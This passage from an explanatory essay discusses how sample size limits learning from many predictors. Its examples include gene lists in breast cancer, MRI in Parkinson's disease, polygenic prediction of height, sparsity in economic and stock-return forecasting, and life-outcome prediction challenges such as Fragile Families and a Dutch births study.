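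A few clinical measurements may contain much of the same information as dozens of genes. *Predictive gene lists for breast cancer prognosis* reports that earlier work found van 't Veer's 70 genes predicted no better than the Nottingham Prognostic Indicator, a clinical score based on the tumour's size, its grade and whether it has reached the lymph nodes.

### One brain volume against 225 measurements

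Researchers have also used brain scans to look for a few measurements that could replace many. In *7 Tesla Quantitative MRI and Machine Learning for Exploratory Motor Subtype Stratification*, Kristoffersen, Unsgård and colleagues (2026) scanned 24 people with Parkinson's disease and 21 healthy people, and calculated 225 variables from each scan: the volumes of nine brain structures and 216 statistics about their tissue. A support vector machine with all the variables classified 62% of people correctly, and the best of five classifiers 69%. Always predicting Parkinson's would be correct for 53%.

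A support vector machine that used only the volume of the putamen, a brain structure involved in movement, did better than one that used all 225 variables. Based on the average volumes in the two groups, this single measurement should be right about 70% of the time, compared with 62% for all the variables. The difference is only about four people out of 45, but it fits the theory that each irrelevant variable adds estimation error.

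The red nucleus was also smaller in people with Parkinson's, and the reported volumes suggest that it separated the groups about as well as the putamen did, so the comparison doesn't show that the putamen is the only relevant structure. The team tried the putamen because earlier studies of other patients had found that it shrinks in Parkinson's. Those studies narrowed 225 candidates down to one, which data from 45 people could hardly have done reliably.

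Kristoffersen and colleagues looked for the best small set of variables in their own data. They took the 12 variables that individually best separated the groups and tested every combination of them with cross-validation. The best combination of seven classified 82% of people correctly. A combination of four variables correctly distinguished two subtypes of the disease in all 23 patients.

These figures are probably much too high, because data from the people used for testing had also been used to choose the variables. Even if all 225 variables were independent noise, the sum of the 12 that differed most between the two subtypes would appear about 95% accurate, before any search through the 4,095 combinations. Kristoffersen and colleagues warn that their results may be artificially high and call for validation in a larger group. The putamen result is less impressive but more credible, because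 the reason for choosing that variable came from outside the data.

### Height and thousands of small effects

Human height is the clearest example of a relationship that was useless for prediction in small samples and became useful in large ones. The variables are common variants, which are places in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter of DNA. Twin studies suggest that inherited differences account for 70% to 90% of the variation in height (*Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height*, 2026), but each common variant has at most a tiny effect.

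The first three large studies together included more than 50,000 people and found 54 relevant regions of the genome. These regions explained only about 5% of the variation, which *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* calls very discouraging. In 2010, a study of more than 180,000 people and nearly three million variants found 180 regions that explained about 10%, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*. Many researchers wondered what accounted for the rest of the inherited variation.

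One possible answer came from a method that estimates how much of the variation in height all the common variants together could explain, without identifying the relevant ones. It takes pairs of people who are not close relatives and checks whether those with slightly more similar DNA are also slightly more similar in height. The stronger this pattern is, the more the variants could explain. *Extent of Height Variability Explained by Known Height-Associated Genetic Variants* reports an estimate of 45%, at a time when the known variants explained only 2% to 10%. The method needs far fewer people than prediction does, because it estimates a single total instead of a weight for every variant. *Beyond Missing Heritability* therefore distinguishes the share of variation that variants could explain from the accuracy of a trained rule.

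A simple model shows how the two are related. Suppose that M independent variables have small effects of similar size, and that the best possible rule would explain a share c of the variation in the outcome. If an analyst estimates each weight separately from n cases, the errors add noise of variance M/n to the predicted score, as they did for the classifier with estimated means. After rescaling, the trained rule explains a share of the variation of about

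R² = c / (1 + M/(n·c))

Common variants near each other are correlated, so their number overstates M. The following table assumes M = 60,000 and c = 0.45.

| People (n) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02% |
| 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 50,000 | 12% |
| 180,000 | 26% |
| 5,000,000 | 44% |

The early studies explained less than the table suggests, mainly because they counted only variants with strong individual evidence. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 separate variants. These explained 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry who were not in the study. A rule with more than a million variants explained 45%, about the limit estimated with the method based on pairs of people.

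This relationship is sparse in the sense that 12,111 is only about 1% of a million candidates, but Verzelen's rule of thumb would require more than 100,000 people for that many relevant variables, even if their effects were strong. The share of variables that are relevant is therefore a poor guide to whether a small sample is enough, which depends on their number and strength relative to n.

The rule also works less well in people without European ancestry, for whom the variants found by Yengo and colleagues explained only about 10% to 20% of the variation in height. Many of the variants are probably stand-ins for nearby ones that affect height, and the correlations between neighbouring variants differ between populations. The stand-ins among gene readings could fail at another hospital for a similar reason.

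For people of European ancestry, more cases can now add little to a rule based on common variants. The gap between 45% and the 70% to 90% from twin studies must therefore have causes other than too few cases, and unmeasured rare variants are a likely one. Research on diseases may be approaching a similar limit. *Polygenic risk score prediction accuracy convergence* (2025) reviewed past genetic predictions for six common diseases and found that accuracy grew quickly at first, but that recent, larger studies have added much less. It concludes that covering more variants is now important for further progress.

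### Economic data with no clear short list

Economists often have dozens or hundreds of possible predictors but only a few hundred months or a few dozen countries of data. In a 2018 VoxEU column, Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri summarised their research on whether such data favour sparse rules, which use only a few predictors. They used a spike-and-slab model, which estimates from the data both the share of relevant predictors and how strongly to shrink their weights. The model can therefore fit either a few large weights or many small ones.

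The next table lists their six data sets, with the sizes from the full paper, *Economic Predictions with Big Data*.

| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Predictors that the model favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 659 | 130 | About a quarter, but unclear which |
| Economic growth of countries | 90 | 60 | All |
| Return on US shares above the interest rate | 68 | 16 | All |
| Returns of individual US shares | About 1.4 million | 144 | Only some, but unclear which |
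| Crime rates in US states | 576 | 285 | Very few |
| Court rulings on government seizure of property | 312 | 138 | Only some, but unclear which |

Only the crime data had a clear sparse pattern. For those data, the model selected one predictor 65% of the time and rarely included any other. In the other five data sets, a clear short list of predictors appeared only when the researchers built in the assumption that very few predictors matter. They concluded that sparsity in economic data may often be an illusion.

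However, the lack of a clear short list of predictors is weaker evidence than a clear dense pattern would be. If two predictors are nearly identical and only one of them matters, the model will include each about half the time. The same ambiguity made the breast cancer lists so different. The two data sets in which the model favored using all the predictors are also the smallest, with 90 and 68 cases, so this result may depend a good deal on the model's assumptions.

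Bruno Fava and Hedibert Lopes made a related objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2021). They found that the degree of sparsity changed with the assumed distribution of the non-zero weights. The model can also include a predictor and then shrink its weight almost to zero, so a high probability of inclusion doesn't necessarily mean that the predictor matters. In their view, the data don't show whether the relationships are sparse or dense. An analyst who wants predictions can still conclude from the original study that committing to a short list of predictors is risky when the data don't show which ones belong on it.

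### Twelve thousand features and twelve months

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou turned 15 predictors of the US stock market's monthly return, such as interest rates and share valuations, into as many as 12,000 random non-linear features. They then fitted ridge regressions to as little as 12 months of data. Investment strategies based on the forecasts did better as the number of features grew, which the researchers explained with a theory related to double descent. If they are right, prediction can succeed with a thousand times as many features as cases.

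Stefan Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that the method does something much simpler. With so many random features, the forecast becomes a weighted sum of the 12 returns in the training data:

forecast = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + a₁₂r₁₂

The weight a_t is large when the predictors in month t were similar to their current values. Interest rates and valuations change slowly, so the most similar months are nearly always the most recent ones. The forecast is therefore high when the market has just gone up, and a strategy based on it amounts to momentum investing (buying what has recently risen). When the predictors fluctuate a lot, even recent months are less similar, so the forecasts shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions.

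The returns do not influence the a's, so the method hardly learns which predictors matter. According to Nagel, it did well because it happened to resemble a momentum strategy that had been profitable over the same period. This explanation seems better, because twelve months of data can determine at most 12 directions among the 12,000 features, and monthly returns are so noisy that even these would be poorly estimated. The useful assumption, that recent returns tend to continue, was already built into the method, so the result does not show that anyone learned a complex relationship from 12 cases.

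### Predicting how children's lives turn out

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, one of the most thorough tests of prediction in social science. The data came from a study that used interviews, tests and home visits to follow the families of children born in large US cities around 2000. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They released the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest for testing.

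In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them from machine-learning methods. The measure of success was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the training average)

so that perfect predictions score 1 and the average scores 0. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

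The organisers also fitted a simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. This regression did only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many others. The other 12,938 variables, and more complex methods of combining them, added very little accuracy.

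The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were more similar to each other than to the truth. The error depended much more on the family than on the method. Every team did badly on the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes, such as children with very high or very low grades.

Even an extremely simple relationship can have a low R², so a low R² does not show that lives are too complex to predict. Suppose 2% of families in one half of a city are evicted and 10% in the other half, and that nothing else affects the risk. A single yes/no variable, which half a family lives in, is then all we need to know to predict its risk. The best possible R² is still only about 0.03, because most families in the riskier half are not evicted.

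A low R² can also come from a dense relationship that would predict well if anyone could learn it. Suppose 13,000 independent variables with equally small effects together explain 60% of the variation in an outcome. By the formula used for height, a rule trained on 2,000 families would explain only about 5%. All 160 teams could fail in the same way, because they all learned from the same families and any sensible method would shrink thousands of uncertain weights towards zero. Agreement between the teams is therefore weaker evidence of irreducible error than it may seem.

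### What a learning curve can separate

A learning curve, which shows how test error changes with the number of training cases, can help distinguish these two explanations. An analyst can draw one from existing data by training the same method on random subsets of the cases, for example an eighth, a quarter and a half of them, and testing each rule on the same held-out cases. The next table compares two imaginary outcomes that give almost the same R² with 2,000 cases. In the first, four variables explain 5% of the variation and nothing else helps. The second is the dense relationship with 13,000 weak variables.

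| Training cases | R² with four relevant variables | R² with 13,000 weak variables |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| 2,000 | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| 4,000 | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| 20,000 | 5.0% | 29% |
| 200,000 | 5.0% | 54% |

Halving the sample from 2,000 cases hardly changes the first R² but cuts the second by almost half. The first curve has levelled off, so collecting more cases would waste money. A larger study would be worthwhile for the second because its R² is still rising steeply, even though its current predictions are just as poor.

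Analysts often summarise such a curve with the formula

test error = floor + b · n^(−c)

where the last term is the estimation error, and b and c are numbers fitted to the curve. The floor is the sum of the irreducible error and the approximation error. To find out how much of it is approximation error, the analyst can try richer families of rules. If trees, neural networks and linear rules all level off at the same error, a wrong choice of family is less likely to be the reason.

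The remaining error is irreducible with the given variables. Measuring better variables may remove part of it, but part would remain whatever anyone measured beforehand. A learning curve for one set of variables can't separate these two parts, so the analyst has to add new variables and see whether the curve's floor drops. For height, the curve for common genetic variants has nearly reached its floor, and the twin studies suggest that other inherited differences could lower that floor.

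A flat learning curve can also mislead, because it shows only that one method has stopped improving. Most methods stay near 50% accuracy on a parity function even with a great many cases. A steep early curve can mislead if it is extended too far, as the two phases of nearest-neighbour learning show. In small samples, the curve may be too uncertain to interpret. With 60 test patients, each point has a standard error of about six percentage points, which is larger than the drop in error for Kim's breast cancer rules between 200 and 500 training cases.

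### Whether more people would make lives predictable

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and co-workers interviewed 40 families from the study behind the Challenge to find out what the predictions had missed. They divide the error into learning error, which comes from having finite data and an imperfect method, and irreducible error. Irreducible error has three sources: events that happen after the data were collected, circumstances that the study never asked about, and answers that describe a family's situation only roughly. Forty interviews can show that these sources exist, but not how much of the error each one accounts for.

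Testing directly whether sample size is the problem requires data on far more people. Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data*, report on a Dutch challenge that came close to such a test. Over 150 people submitted more than 70 models to predict who would have a child within three years. They could use government registers with detailed histories of people's lives, covering the entire population of the Netherlands, and a much smaller survey with information the registers lack, such as whether people intended to have children.

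Predictions from both the survey and the register data were only modestly accurate. Chance in conception and fetal survival limits how accurate predictions can be, but even the best models stayed below that limit. Despite having far fewer cases, the survey models did slightly better than the register models. Adding the best register model's prediction as a variable in the best survey model improved the results only slightly.

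Sivak and Stulp conclude that small samples are unlikely to be the main reason for the modest accuracy. The comparison supports them, because a better set of questions improved prediction more than millions of additional people did. A relationship with thousands of weak effects, like the one for height, should have been much easier to learn from the registers, provided they contained the right variables. The models may still have missed some complicated pattern in the life histories, since even a whole population is too small to learn an arbitrary function of many variables. But more cases could not have given the models data on events that had not happened yet, such as a couple meeting, separating or changing their minds during the following three years.
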